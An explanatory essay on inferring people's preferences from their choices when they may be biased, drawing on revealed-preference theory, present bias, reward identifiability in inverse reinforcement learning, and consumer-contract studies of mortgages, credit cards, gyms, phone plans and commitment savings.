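# Inferring preferences from choices when the chooser may be biased

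## What choices can and cannot show about preferences

Inferring preferences from choices means working out what people want from what they pick. Economists do this to estimate demand or judge a policy, and computer scientists do it to build machines that learn people's goals from their behaviour. The inference is easy if people always pick what is best for them, but hard if they may be making mistakes, because an observer can't always tell a choice that serves the chooser from one that harms them.

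In *Regulating for rationality*, the legal scholar Alan Schwartz (2015) describes two people, call them Marta and Colin, who sign the same variable-rate mortgage, a home loan whose interest rate goes up later. Marta has a steady job with a promotion in prospect, and she has good reason to think her salary will cover the higher payments. The loan lets her buy a better home than her present income would support. Colin has no such prospects. He expects house prices to climb far above today's level, which would let him refinance before the higher rate hurts him. If prices stay flat, he cannot refinance and may lose the house. A regulator cannot tell from the signed contracts which borrower is in which position. Schwartz argues that many consumer contracts are like this, good for some signers and bad for others.

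A person's preference is what they would rank higher by their own standards, and their choice is what they actually pick. Marta's choice follows from her preferences. Colin also wants a good home he can keep, but a bias, or systematic error, leads him to a contract he would have turned down if he had made a better forecast.

### Revealed preference

Economists' standard method for inferring preferences from choices is called revealed preference. If a person takes one option when she could have had another, the economist infers that she ranks the option she took at least as high. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish a person's mental preferences, which are her actual attitudes to things, from her behavioural preferences, which are the ranking that would reproduce her choices. Mental preferences include attitudes to things she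 never gets to choose, such as the season. They point out that the standard approach assumes the two rankings are identical.

Suppose Marta can take the variable-rate loan (V), take a fixed-rate loan (F) or keep renting (R), and an observer sees what she chooses from every menu of two or more of these options. She takes V whenever it is available, and she takes F when the choice is between F and R. The ranking V, then F, then R fits all four choices.

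This finding is informative because only six of the 24 possible patterns of choice from those four menus (three answers for the full menu, two for each pair) fit any ranking, leaving ties aside. The other 18 break a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires someone who picks an option from a large menu to pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. A person who takes V from the full menu but F when renting is unavailable breaks this condition. Rubinstein and Salant state the general result that a person's choices maximise some ranking exactly when they meet the condition.

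Real data rarely cover every menu. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, explain that social scientists therefore rely on a stricter condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles. Someone who chooses V when F is available, and another time chooses F when R is available, must never choose R when V is available. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff also note that no consistency condition can show whether a person who is content to take either of two options finds them equally good or cannot compare them. In one proposed test, the observer adds a small bonus to one option and checks whether that decides the choice, but this requires assuming that the person values the bonus.

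Consistent choices show that some ranking reproduces what a person does, but not that the ranking is the person's own. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone with clear desires and measurable happiness who always acts to minimize that happiness, perhaps because she follows a rule of thumb unrelated to what she wants. Her choices are perfectly consistent. If she would be happiest renting and unhappiest with the variable-rate loan, she makes the same four choices as Marta. This is, as they say, an extreme example. In their more ordinary one, an employer gets the files of candidates A and B, stacked alphabetically, and chooses A because A's file is on top. An observer who concludes that the employer thinks A is the better candidate is wrong, since the employer ignored what the files contained.

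Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that even unlimited data on fully rational choices cannot show which situations make people better off, because well-being may depend on the menu as well as on the item chosen from it. For example, a man might eat the candy whenever there is candy and an apple in the house, but be happier with only the apple there, free of temptation. If throwing out the candy himself would make him feel weak, he never does it, and none of his choices will show that he would be glad to find it gone. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the satisfaction from an option does not depend on what else was on offer. Kőszegi and Rabin think that assumption is reasonable in many cases and do not want to give up revealed preference, but they object that economists treat the assumption as if choices had confirmed it.

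### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic error, as opposed to a random one, that leads a person to choose something other than what best serves their preferences. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) contains a simple model of random error, in which a person picks the best option with some probability and otherwise picks any of the others with equal chance. With three options and an 80% chance of picking the best, the person picks each of the other two 10% of the time. An observer who sees enough choices can then identify the favourite by counting which option the person picks most often.

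Observing more choices does not correct for a bias, which pushes the same way every time. The standard example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a person who prefers to bet on tails after six heads, on heads after six tails, and has no preference before any flips. This person could be mistaken about the odds, or could simply enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin call the latter kind of preference "wacky", which seems fair for coin flips. With mortgages, it is harder to dismiss either explanation, because many people have sound reasons to take one out.

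Random error can also look like a change in preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) identifies which experimental results could come from stable preferences plus noise, and these include the results of many experiments. A mismatch between what people choose and how they value the same things is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that their preferences have shifted.

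Missing information is a separate problem. Schwartz recalls that before the US Truth in Lending Act, lenders quoted interest in various complicated ways that borrowers struggled to compare. The act made lenders state a single annual percentage rate. This helps borrowers who reason well but lack that number, but it doesn't help Colin, who may know exactly what his contract requires and still be too optimistic about house prices.

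Bad luck is also different from bias, so a repossessed house is weak evidence that its owner made a mistake. Marta's decision was good given what she knew, even if her employer shuts down and she loses her home. If prices soar, Colin may refinance without trouble, but his reasoning was still poor.

All of this assumes that the person has a preference that their choices fail to match, which is sometimes doubtful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises this doubt about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models in which people compare pairs of answers and are asked to mark the one they prefer. Some of these choices reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on how the question is presented, and some reflect no preference.

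### Present bias

Present bias is extra weight on immediate costs and benefits. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) summarises the usual model, in which a person counts utility she feels now in full and utility that arrives x periods from now only βδˣ as much. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and compounds with each period of delay, while β is a single further discount on everything later than now. If β = 1, the person is time-consistent, meaning that, barring new information, she will still want to follow today's plan for next week when next week comes. If β is below 1, she is present-biased.

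In an example from Collins's *Sophisticated present bias*, a man owes a library fine and can pay $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, and he may change his mind along the way. He has β = ½ and δ = 1, so every later payment feels half its size. Today the three options feel like losses of $10, $7.50 and $12.50, so he plans to pay next week. Next week, the $15 feels like the full $15, while the $25 still feels like $12.50, so he puts it off again and pays the largest fine.

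This man is naive, meaning he does not foresee his future bias. A sophisticated borrower has the same β but knows she would put off paying next week too. She is therefore choosing between paying $10 now and $25 in two weeks, which feel like $10 and $12.50, so she pays today. Laibson (2018), in lecture slides, describes two smokers. The sophisticated one wishes she would quit next week but expects not to, while the naive one is sure he will, despite years of failing to. People can also be partially naive, meaning they are aware of their bias but tend to underestimate it.

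Foreseeing one's own lack of self-control can lead to worse choices when the pleasure comes first. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), three people each have a coupon for one film over four Saturdays, and the films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The time-consistent person waits for the last film. The naive person, with β = ½, plans to wait but gives in on the third Saturday. The sophisticated person, with the same β, sees the worst film on the first Saturday because she expects to give in later anyway, so waiting is hardly worth it.

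Calling any of this a bias involves a judgement. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure a person's welfare by their long-run utility, which amounts to setting β to 1, and they acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion for welfare. Someone who insisted that today really matters twice as much to her would be rejecting their measure, and her behaviour could not prove her wrong.

### Identification and observational equivalence

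A time-consistent borrower with the same library fine also pays $10 today, because it is the smallest sum. The librarian's records for her and for the sophisticated borrower are identical. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observable data, so that the data cannot favour either. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, some people keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper by weight. Their receipts would be the same whether they were guarding against their own appetite or wrongly predicting, each time, that they would not want much.

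A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) formalizes this by requiring all parameter values that would generate the same data to agree on the quantity. For the two borrowers who paid on the first day, β is not identified, since both 1 and ½ fit. The same test applies to a single comparison between options. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), an observer may conclude that a person prefers x to y only if every candidate preference that fits the choices and meets the paper's assumptions ranks x above y. Choices can settle some comparisons this way and leave others open.

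When a machine infers a reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a proof of one such result. Even if an expert's behaviour follows a known and nearly optimal rule, an observer can add to the expert's rewards a set of credits and debits that cancel out along any path without changing the behaviour.

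A different kind of data can help when more data of the same kind cannot. Suppose the library's payment desk is shut today, so both borrowers must decide next week. The time-consistent borrower then pays $15. The sophisticated borrower, to whom $25 a week later feels like $12.50, waits and pays $25. Assumptions can also replace missing data, but they may be wrong. A librarian who assumes that everybody is time-consistent fixes β at 1 and is wrong about one of her two borrowers.

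### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some of what choices cannot reveal about preferences does not matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent who gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four different states. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent who maximises these new rewards behaves exactly like the original agent in every possible environment, because only the zero point and the unit have changed.

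They contrast this with a case where two reward functions both explain what an agent did in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. They prove that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to remove this second kind of ambiguity. But the proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, so it doesn't help distinguish a preference from a mistake.

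How much an ambiguity matters also depends on what the observer wants to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine built only to imitate someone can work with the wrong preferences if they help it imitate, but a machine built to find out what the person wants needs the right ones. In the library, the librarian can decide whether to withdraw the later payment dates without knowing β, because both borrowers pay $10 today either way. But β matters when deciding whether to close the desk this week, because closing it would cost one borrower an extra $5 and the other an extra $15.

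Ambiguity is harmful when the right way to help depends on which explanation is true. Banning the variable-rate mortgage would protect Colin but deny Marta a home she can afford. Kőszegi and Rabin raise the same difficulty about 18-year-olds who start on a lifelong addiction. A drug policymaker would want to know whether these teenagers are carrying out a well-judged plan for their own lives, in which case restrictions only get in their way, or making a mistake that restrictions might prevent.

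The two explanations imply opposite ways to help Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy chooser, who always does what is worst for her. If her choices reflect what she wants, a helper should get her the variable-rate loan, but if they are the reverse of what she wants, the helper should keep her renting. Offering her new menus would not show which explanation is right, because she would choose from each of them just as Marta does. The same problem arises with other choosers, since any behaviour fits almost any reward function if the observer can freely choose the planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions.

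## One contract that suits some customers and harms others

Schwartz thinks many scholars and regulators picture a consumer market as offering either a single contract that nobody should accept, or two contracts, A and B, where A attracts irrational customers and B attracts rational ones. In such a market, a regulator could spot the harmful contract by reading it, so it would matter little that nobody can see what the signers want. The regulator could then nudge people towards B, change or ban the worst terms in A, or ban A altogether.

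Schwartz agrees that some customers make serious mistakes, but objects that many markets have no contract A. Marta and Colin, for instance, sign the same mortgage.

His other example is a credit card with a low introductory rate and high late fees. One customer takes it because she rightly expects to pay on time. Another expects to pay late sometimes but would rather borrow on the card than from a payday lender or a pawnshop, so for her the late fees are the interest on a loan. Both have chosen well. A third customer takes the card because she looks only at the introductory rate, a bias Schwartz calls myopia. She is also present-biased and does not foresee that she will overspend, so the late fees surprise her. A regulator who steers people away from this card helps the third customer but makes the other two worse off.

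### The mismatch cost

Everyone who signs a contract pays its price. Some also bear what Schwartz calls a mismatch cost, which arises when a customer "makes a contract that her rational self would have rejected". If Colin had forecast house prices sensibly, he would have chosen a different contract, borrowed less, and had a better chance of keeping his home. The surprised cardholder would have picked a card whose payments she could keep up with more easily.

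Schwartz gives the definition in words, but it is easy to write as two inequalities. Let u be what the terms of the contract are worth to a customer, p the price, and m the mismatch cost she should expect when she signs. A contract attracts both rational and irrational customers when

- u > p for everyone who signs, and
- u < p + m for some of them.

The first inequality explains why they all sign. A rational signer has no mismatch cost, and a biased signer has one but doesn't account for it, so each compares u with p and sees that u is larger. The second inequality means that some signers are worse off in expectation than if they had not signed. Since m is an expected cost, Colin's is positive on the day he signs, however house prices turn out.

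### Three customers with the same card

Suppose a credit card is worth 100 each to Nina and Tom, before any late fees, and its price is 80. Nina always pays on time, so she gains 20 by taking the card. Tom has a 50% chance of incurring a late fee of 60, which he ignores when he signs. The fee costs him 30 on average, so he loses 10 by taking the card.

If a share q of customers are like Tom and the rest are like Nina, the average gain per customer is 20(1 − q) − 10q, or 20 − 30q. When half the customers are like Tom, the average gain is 5. It falls to zero when q is 2/3 and is negative above that. But everyone signs whatever the value of q, because Tom expects to gain 20, just as Nina does. A regulator therefore can't tell from the card's popularity whether it does more good than harm.

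Nina also benefits from Tom's mistake. Suppose the regulator bans the fee, late payment costs the bank nothing, and the bank raises the price to keep its income the same. The new price is 80 + 30q, and every customer now gains 20 − 30q, which was the average gain before the ban. If q is 1/2, Nina and Tom gain 5 each. If q is above 2/3, the new price is more than 100 and nobody takes the card. So the ban just moves money from Nina to Tom if the card does good on average, but removes the card from the market if it does harm on average.

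The bank's fee records may not be enough to identify customers like Tom. They rule out customers like Nina, who never pays a fee, but there may also be customers like Ruth, who pays the fee as often as Tom does but foresees it. Ruth values the terms at 150, perhaps because her only other source of credit is a pawnshop.

| Customer | Value of terms | Price | Average late fee | Gain the customer expects | True average gain |
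|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tom | 100 | 80 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Ruth | 150 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Tom's and Ruth's fee records look the same. The fee is part of the price for Ruth, and she correctly puts that price at 110 on average. For Tom it is a mismatch cost, because he would have turned the card down at 110. Suppose the records show that 80% of customers pay fees as often as Tom and Ruth do, and the other 20% never pay any. Customers lose 4 on average if all the fee payers are like Tom, and gain 36 if they are all like Ruth.

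Even if the regulator could prove that a customer did not foresee the fee, the card might not have harmed her. Suppose she ignores the fee, as Tom does, but values the terms at 150. She expects to gain 70 and actually gains 40. She would have signed even if she had foreseen the fee, so she bears no mismatch cost. To identify the customers the card harms, the regulator has to know both what they expected and what the terms are worth to them.

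### Several biases at once

So far each customer has had at most one bias. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in the consumer group Public Citizen's *Alan Schwartz Article Argues for Assuming Rational Consumers*, Schwartz points out that people have many biases, and not all the same ones. Psychologists have found these errors in laboratory experiments. To use the findings, a regulator would need to predict when real customers make the same errors, and so what fraction of the contracts in a market come from bias, which is q in the example. Schwartz argues that psychologists have no theory that could predict this fraction.

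He adds that we cannot tell from current theory how several biases interact within one person. Suppose Tom ignores the late fee but also underestimates how useful the card would be, and thinks its terms are worth 75. He turns the card down because it is priced at 80. His decision is right, but only because his two mistakes cancel out. If an advertisement corrects his view of the card's usefulness, he signs and loses 10. A regulator who knows about only one of his biases could therefore make him worse off by correcting it.

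Biases can also differ from one person to the next. Suppose another customer, Omar, would always pay on time, as Nina does, but wrongly believes he has a 50% chance of paying the fee. He expects the card to cost him 10 overall, so he refuses it and misses a gain of 20. A stern warning about late fees might protect Tom, but it would not help Omar and might deter more people like him. Omar is also harder to find than Tom, because he never signs anything. Beliefs about house prices can also be biased in opposite directions. A borrower who expects a run of price rises to continue will be too keen on a variable-rate mortgage, while one who commits the gambler's fallacy will think a fall is due and be too wary of the same mortgage.

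Schwartz also discusses reference dependence, which means valuing an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, such as what one expected to pay. Such tastes are easy to confuse with errors. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of a 60 fee, which costs her 6 on average, and she pays 10 extra for a card without late fees. She may wrongly believe that the chance is 20%, so avoiding the fee seems worth 12 when she is actually overpaying by 4. Or she may know the true chance but hate surprise charges so much that she counts each one double, in which case avoiding the fee really is worth 12 to her and she is better off by 2. She makes the same choice either way. One could still argue that hating surprise charges that much is itself a mistake, but the purchase does not show whether it is.

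Partly because of these difficulties, Schwartz wants regulators to rely on evidence of what actual customers do and, when that evidence is missing or unclear, to presume that customers chose rationally.

### Deferred costs as a sign of bias

Regulators can also look at what lenders choose to offer. Bar-Gill (2009), in *The Law, Economics and Psychology of Subprime Mortgage Contracts*, argues that lenders designed many American home loans around their borrowers' biases. In 2006, lenders made almost three million subprime loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers. Most started with a low interest rate, commonly for two years, and then switched to a higher one. When the rate went up, the monthly payment could as much as double.

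Bar-Gill explains the design with a small example. One loan costs the borrower 5 now and 5 later, and another costs 3 now and 8 later. The lender breaks even on either loan, so the second, which costs 11 in total, is wasteful. But a borrower who sees later payments as half their true size thinks the first loan costs 7.5 and the second costs 7. She takes the second, so lenders offer it. More competition would not help, because a lender who offered only the cheaper loan would lose her to a rival.

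In this example, the choice of contract does show who is biased. A rational borrower takes the first loan and a biased borrower takes the second, as in the picture that Schwartz rejects. But Bar-Gill leaves out time discounting for simplicity, so the example includes nobody like Marta. If she expects her salary to double, she may reasonably feel that paying a dollar later is only half as painful as paying one now. She then also arrives at 7.5 and 7, and takes the second loan. In general, the second loan appeals to anyone who gives later payments less than two-thirds of the weight of present ones, for whatever reason. A deferred cost is therefore a sign that many borrowers give later payments little weight, but not that they are wrong to do so.

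Bar-Gill considers the good reasons a borrower might have for choosing a loan with a low initial rate. She may expect her income to rise enough to cover the later payments. He grants that this is true of some people, such as law students about to graduate, and cites evidence that younger households with a college education were more likely to choose these loans. But ordinary pay rises would not keep up with the jump in payments, and there are too few students and trainees to account for millions of loans. He also argues that irregular income does not explain many of the loans, since a rational borrower could save in good months and make level payments.

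A borrower may instead expect to avoid the higher payments by refinancing in time. That works if her credit score improves, market rates fall or house prices rise. It is harder to say which of these borrowers were unreasonable, because many did refinance before the crisis, and many others lost the option when lenders tightened credit. Bar-Gill reports that Countrywide, a large lender, would have refused 89% of its 2006 borrowers under the affordability standards the Federal Reserve later adopted. This suggests that very few of them could be sure of making the later payments, but it does not show how many had good reason to expect to refinance.

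The borrower may instead be speculating. If house prices rise, she sells at a profit, and if they fall, she stops paying and lets the bank take the house. In several of the states where subprime lending was most common, such as California and Nevada, the law stops the lender from claiming her other assets. Bar-Gill estimates that default still costs many borrowers tens of thousands of dollars, but the gamble can be rational if a price rise is likely enough. However, the economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller found that many home buyers expect recent price rises to continue more than past prices justify. Bar-Gill concludes that the market contained both rational and irrational speculators, and that their relative numbers are an open question.

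That concession brings him close to Schwartz. Bar-Gill says outright that the rational explanations hold for the more sophisticated borrowers and the behavioural one for the less sophisticated. He also gives a reason to think that q was large in this market, based on comparing the number of loans with what is known about people's incomes and expectations. This is the sort of evidence that Schwartz asks for. The contract terms alone would be a poor guide to q. Bar-Gill notes that American lenders have offered similar loans to safer borrowers since the early 1980s, that interest-only mortgages are standard in Britain, and that companies borrow on interest-only terms when they issue bonds.

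Bar-Gill gives one reason why contracts might still separate rational customers from biased ones. A lender that can't tell them apart can offer two contracts and let customers choose. He cites a bank that offered two credit cards, one of which charged a yearly fee but less interest. However, this sorts customers by how much they expect to owe, not by whether those expectations are right. Suppose the fee is $20 a year and the rate on that card is five percentage points lower. A customer who will owe $100 on average should skip the fee, since the lower rate would save her only $5 a year. A customer who wrongly expects to owe $100, and ends up owing $1,000, makes the same choice and pays $30 a year more than she needed to.

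### Fine print that rational customers accept

Late fees and rising rates affect many customers, but other terms in the small print, such as a clause that sends disputes to arbitration, rarely matter to anyone, and many of them favour the seller. Economists have often argued that competition should force sellers to offer better terms. In *The Microfoundations of Standard Form Contracts*, Klick (2005) discusses Russell Korobkin's explanation for why bad terms survive, which is that buyers can attend to only a few features of a product. One review that Korobkin cites found that people generally compare about three products on no more than five features. Sellers therefore compete on price and appearance, and save money by worsening the terms that nobody looks at.

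Klick agrees that this fits the casual evidence, but he offers another explanation that doesn't involve bias. Buyers differ in how much their time is worth, so busy people accept the standard terms while people with time to spare haggle for better ones. A seller who starts with harsh terms can therefore charge busy customers more for what they get, which economists call price discrimination.

Suppose it takes an hour to get a harsh clause removed, and removing it is worth $30 to any buyer. A lawyer who values her hour at $50 is right to sign the contract as it stands. A student who values his hour at $10 haggles and gains $20. A second student, who also values his hour at $10, signs without noticing the clause. The seller has the same signed contract from the lawyer and the second student, but only the student made a mistake.

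Klick does not show that his explanation is correct, and it works only where sellers will give way to a customer who complains. He mainly objects that when the data contradict a standard economic model, researchers too often adopt some bias found in the laboratory as the explanation, although the failure of one theory is not evidence for any particular rival. He would accept a bias as the explanation only if it could account for differences between people and changes over time. If he is right about these contracts, the people who accept harsh terms should be mostly those whose time is most valuable, whereas Korobkin's account implies that they should be those who find it hardest to take in a long list of features. Both explanations could easily be true, each for different customers.

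Customers might also have good reason not to read contracts at all. *Rationality's Reach* (Badawi, 2014), a review of a later book by Bar-Gill, describes the legal scholar Avery Katz's model of this. If customers did read, sellers would write terms just good enough to make signing worthwhile. That small gain wouldn't justify the effort of reading, so nobody reads. Sellers know this and offer the worst terms the law allows. Customers expect those terms and take them into account when deciding what to pay.

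Everyone in this model is worse off than they could be, because customers would pay for better terms if they had an easy way to check them. But nobody makes a mistake or bears a mismatch cost, since the customer's rational self signs the contract. If customers instead assume that the unread terms are harmless, as Bar-Gill thinks some do, they buy too much. The contract may be identical in both cases. Badawi suspects that the effort of reading is the bigger problem, partly because it affects every customer and not only the optimistic ones.

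The remedies also differ. A clear summary of the terms would correct a customer who wrongly thinks they are good, but it would do little for one who already assumes the worst. Badawi nevertheless agrees with Bar-Gill about deferred costs. He is persuaded that people make mistakes about late fees, but he doubts that disclosure will correct them. He thinks customers often know what a late payment costs but wrongly believe they will have the discipline to pay on time.

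## How large the losses are in real contracts

Some firms record which contract each customer chose and how much the customer then used the service. Researchers can calculate from these records what the same usage would have cost under another available contract. The difference between that amount and what the customer paid is a rough guide to the mismatch cost, although it also includes bad luck.

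### Gym memberships

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month for a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled, pay ten months' fees in advance for a full year, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

The study includes 866 monthly members who had no large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months, they went 4.4 times a month on average and paid $17.27 a visit. About 80% of them would have paid less if they had made the same visits with passes. Members who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they spent over their whole membership. The other 20% chose well, and some of them paid less than $8 a visit, so the same contract suited some members and cost others a lot, much as Schwartz's mortgage did.

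Bad luck is a poor explanation for an average loss this large. Some members get injured or busy and go less than they expected, but others should go more, and over hundreds of people the two should roughly cancel out. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked people in a Californian shopping mall how often they would visit their gym in the next month, the average answer was 9.5 times. Members of the New England clubs went about 4.2 times a month. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but someone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to buy the monthly contract.

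DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several other explanations. Some people dislike unpredictable bills, but the sums are too small for this to matter much. Others may find passes a nuisance, but buying one takes only a short form, and avoiding it would explain their choice only if they valued the time at more than $70. Members are also unlikely to have chosen the monthly contract because they didn't know about the cheaper option, since 1,566 monthly members whose health insurer had told them they could pay $6 a visit still paid $10.31. This does not rule out the possibility that a salesperson persuaded them.

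Members may also have had a good reason to overpay. Someone who knows she is present-biased may like a flat fee because it gets her to go more often by making each visit free at the door. DellaVigna and Malmendier test this explanation by looking at how long members took to cancel. Suppose a member could save $1 a day by leaving, cancelling takes effort she values at $15, and her β is 0.7. The effort feels like $15 if she cancels today but only $10.50 if she cancels tomorrow, plus 70 cents for the extra day's fee. A naive member therefore keeps putting it off, while a sophisticated one foresees this and cancels sooner.

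They calculate that a sophisticated member would delay cancelling for less than 15 days on average, even with a β of 0.5, while a naive member with a β of 0.7 would delay for more than 60 days. The actual gap between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract averaged 2.3 full months, at a cost of $187. For a fifth of these members, the gap was at least four months. Members who paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel, as expected if the same overconfidence caused both.

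Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations, but not the high cost per visit in the early months. People who knew they were forgetful should also have avoided a contract that renews automatically. Yet monthly members, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely than yearly members to still be enrolled after about a year. Those who started with the yearly contract, which expired instead of renewing, lost nothing on average compared with using passes.

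### Two credit cards

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues found much smaller losses in *Do Consumers Choose the Right Credit Contracts?* (2015). They followed 155,376 accounts at a large American bank from 1997 to 1999. New customers chose between two cards like those Bar-Gill mentions, one with a yearly fee and one with a higher interest rate. For one group of customers, the fee was $23 and the difference in rates was 4.15 percentage points, so the card with the fee was cheaper for anyone whose debt would average more than about $554.

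About 40% of customers ended up with the card that cost them more. Most of them had paid the fee and then borrowed too little to justify it, so they lost at most $23 a year. Customers who skipped the fee and then borrowed heavily could lose far more, but only 225 accounts lost over $200 a year.

Even the 40% figure may overstate how many people made a mistake. A customer might have a 12% chance of owing $5,000 all year and an 88% chance of owing nothing. Paying the $23 fee saves her $207.50 if she borrows, or about $25 on average, so she is right to pay it. But out of 100 customers like her, 88 will never borrow, and a researcher who looks at their accounts afterwards will conclude that all 88 chose wrongly.

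The averages fit this explanation. Customers who paid the fee gained an average of $22 a year by doing so, although 55% of them would have done better without it. Customers who did not pay it would have lost an average of $1.90 a year by paying. So each group chose correctly on average, unlike the gym's monthly members.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless doubt that unexpected events explain all the wrong choices. They looked separately at customers who had at least $25,000 in the bank, including $5,000 they could easily withdraw. These people should rarely need to borrow on a card in an emergency. Yet 10% of those who did not pay the fee owed more than $1,200 on average, close to the share of about 12% among all customers who did not pay it. And about 40% of the wealthy customers who paid the fee never borrowed.

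Customers made fewer mistakes when more money was at stake. Of those who would have saved up to $25 a year by paying the fee, 37% did not pay it, compared with fewer than 7% of those who would have saved over $300. People may take more care over larger sums, but the customers with the most to gain were also the heaviest borrowers, who may have found it easiest to predict that they would borrow.

Only about 4% of customers ever switched cards. Of those who switched to the card without a fee, 93% had been on the wrong card before and 96% were on the right one afterwards, which looks like learning. Many of those who never switched may have had too little to gain, but that hardly explains the few who kept losing hundreds of dollars.

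### Phone plans

Many phone customers choose a flat monthly price when paying by use would have cost them less. Miravete (2000), in *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, argues that this is not good evidence of irrationality. Using data from a 1986 telephone tariff experiment in Kentucky, he found that people's expectations about their future calls played a major role in their choices, which he sees as strong evidence that they chose rationally. Stanford GSB (2007) describes research by Narayanan that reaches a similar conclusion. Customers often picked the wrong plan because they had to guess how much they would call, but they learned from their mistakes.

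Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, are less reassuring about mobile phones. They analysed bills from 2002 to 2004, when a typical plan included a monthly allowance of minutes and charged a high price for extra minutes. They explain in a 2011 draft that they inferred how much each customer expected to call from her choice of plan, then compared this with her actual calls. They found that customers were overconfident, meaning they underestimated how much their use would vary.

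A customer can be right about her average use and still lose money this way. Suppose a plan costs $40 a month for 300 minutes and 40 cents for each extra minute. She uses 200 minutes in half of the months and 400 in the other half, but expects to use 300 every month. She expects to pay $40 a month but pays $60 on average. Another plan, at 17 cents a minute with no fixed fee, would have cost her $51 on average. Her neighbour does use 300 minutes every month, so the first plan is cheaper for him.

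Grubb and Osborne estimate that warning customers when they reached their allowance would have made them worse off by an average of $33 a year in 2002 to 2004, because carriers would have changed their prices in response. American carriers later agreed to send such warnings.

These studies disagree partly because they cover different contracts. Their estimates also depend on what the researchers assume. Grubb and Osborne can infer what customers expected only by assuming that each customer picked the best plan given her expectations. If some customers picked a plan because a salesperson recommended it, the researchers would mistake the salesperson's influence for a false belief.

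### Contracts that penalise people for breaking their own plans

A person who knows she is present-biased may want a commitment contract, which makes her pay a penalty if she breaks her own plan. Whether the contract helps her depends on how accurately she judges her bias.

Suppose Lina earns 1,000 pesos a month and wants a sewing machine that costs 1,800 and is worth 2,000 to her. If she saves 800 this month, she can buy the machine next month instead of spending that month's 1,000 pesos on other things. She would gain 1,000 next month, but because her β is ½, she values that gain at only 500 now. This is less than the 800 she would give up, so she does not save. A penalty of 300 for not saving would be just enough to change her mind.

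Now suppose she can choose a penalty in advance. She picks the smallest one she thinks will work, because an emergency might force her to pay it. The result depends on what she believes her β will be when it is time to save.

| β Lina expects | Penalty she chooses | What she does | Her gain in pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 300 | Saves | 200 |
| 0.51 | 290 | Does not save, pays the penalty | −290 |
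| 0.7 | 100 | Does not save, pays the penalty | −100 |
| 0.9 | None | Does not save | 0 |

The contract helps Lina if she predicts her β correctly. If she expects a β of 0.9, she thinks she can save without help and never signs. The contract harms her only if she recognizes some of her bias but not all of it, and the harm is greatest when her prediction is only slightly too high.

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) develops this model and reports an experiment with 913 people, mostly women, in low-income areas of the southern Philippines. A local bank offered half of them, chosen at random, an account that required regular deposits towards a goal. People who signed up chose their own penalty, subject to a minimum, which the bank would give to charity if they fell three deposits behind. About 27% of those offered the account signed up, and 80% of those who did chose the lowest penalty allowed.

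People who were offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more by their goal dates than a comparison group, which had saved 27. But of the 114 who signed up, 51 completed their plans. The other 63, or 55%, defaulted and incurred penalties of 150 to 300 pesos. These penalties equalled one or two days' wages, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the project. Nearly half of the defaulters lost everything they had put into the account.

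Some of those who defaulted may have chosen sensibly and then had an emergency, but random emergencies should cause a similar share of the remaining savers to drop out each week. In John's follow-up survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, yet 31% of those who signed up never made another deposit after opening the account. When a tropical storm hit the region in December, 41 of the 63 had already defaulted.

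John thinks many of these customers expected too much of themselves. To identify present bias, she asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. To measure how much temptation they reported, she asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers, and compared how many they would ideally use in the first year with how many they would be tempted to use. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to sign up and then default, as the model predicts for people who are only partly aware of their present bias. These measures are rough. Customers with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often, so some may have misjudged their families rather than themselves.

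The account may still have done more good than harm. The defaulters lost a total of 11,370 pesos, so the 51 successful savers needed to gain only 223 pesos each to outweigh that. Most defaulters (71%) and 35% of the successful savers did not want the account again, though some of the successful savers may have had nothing more to save for.

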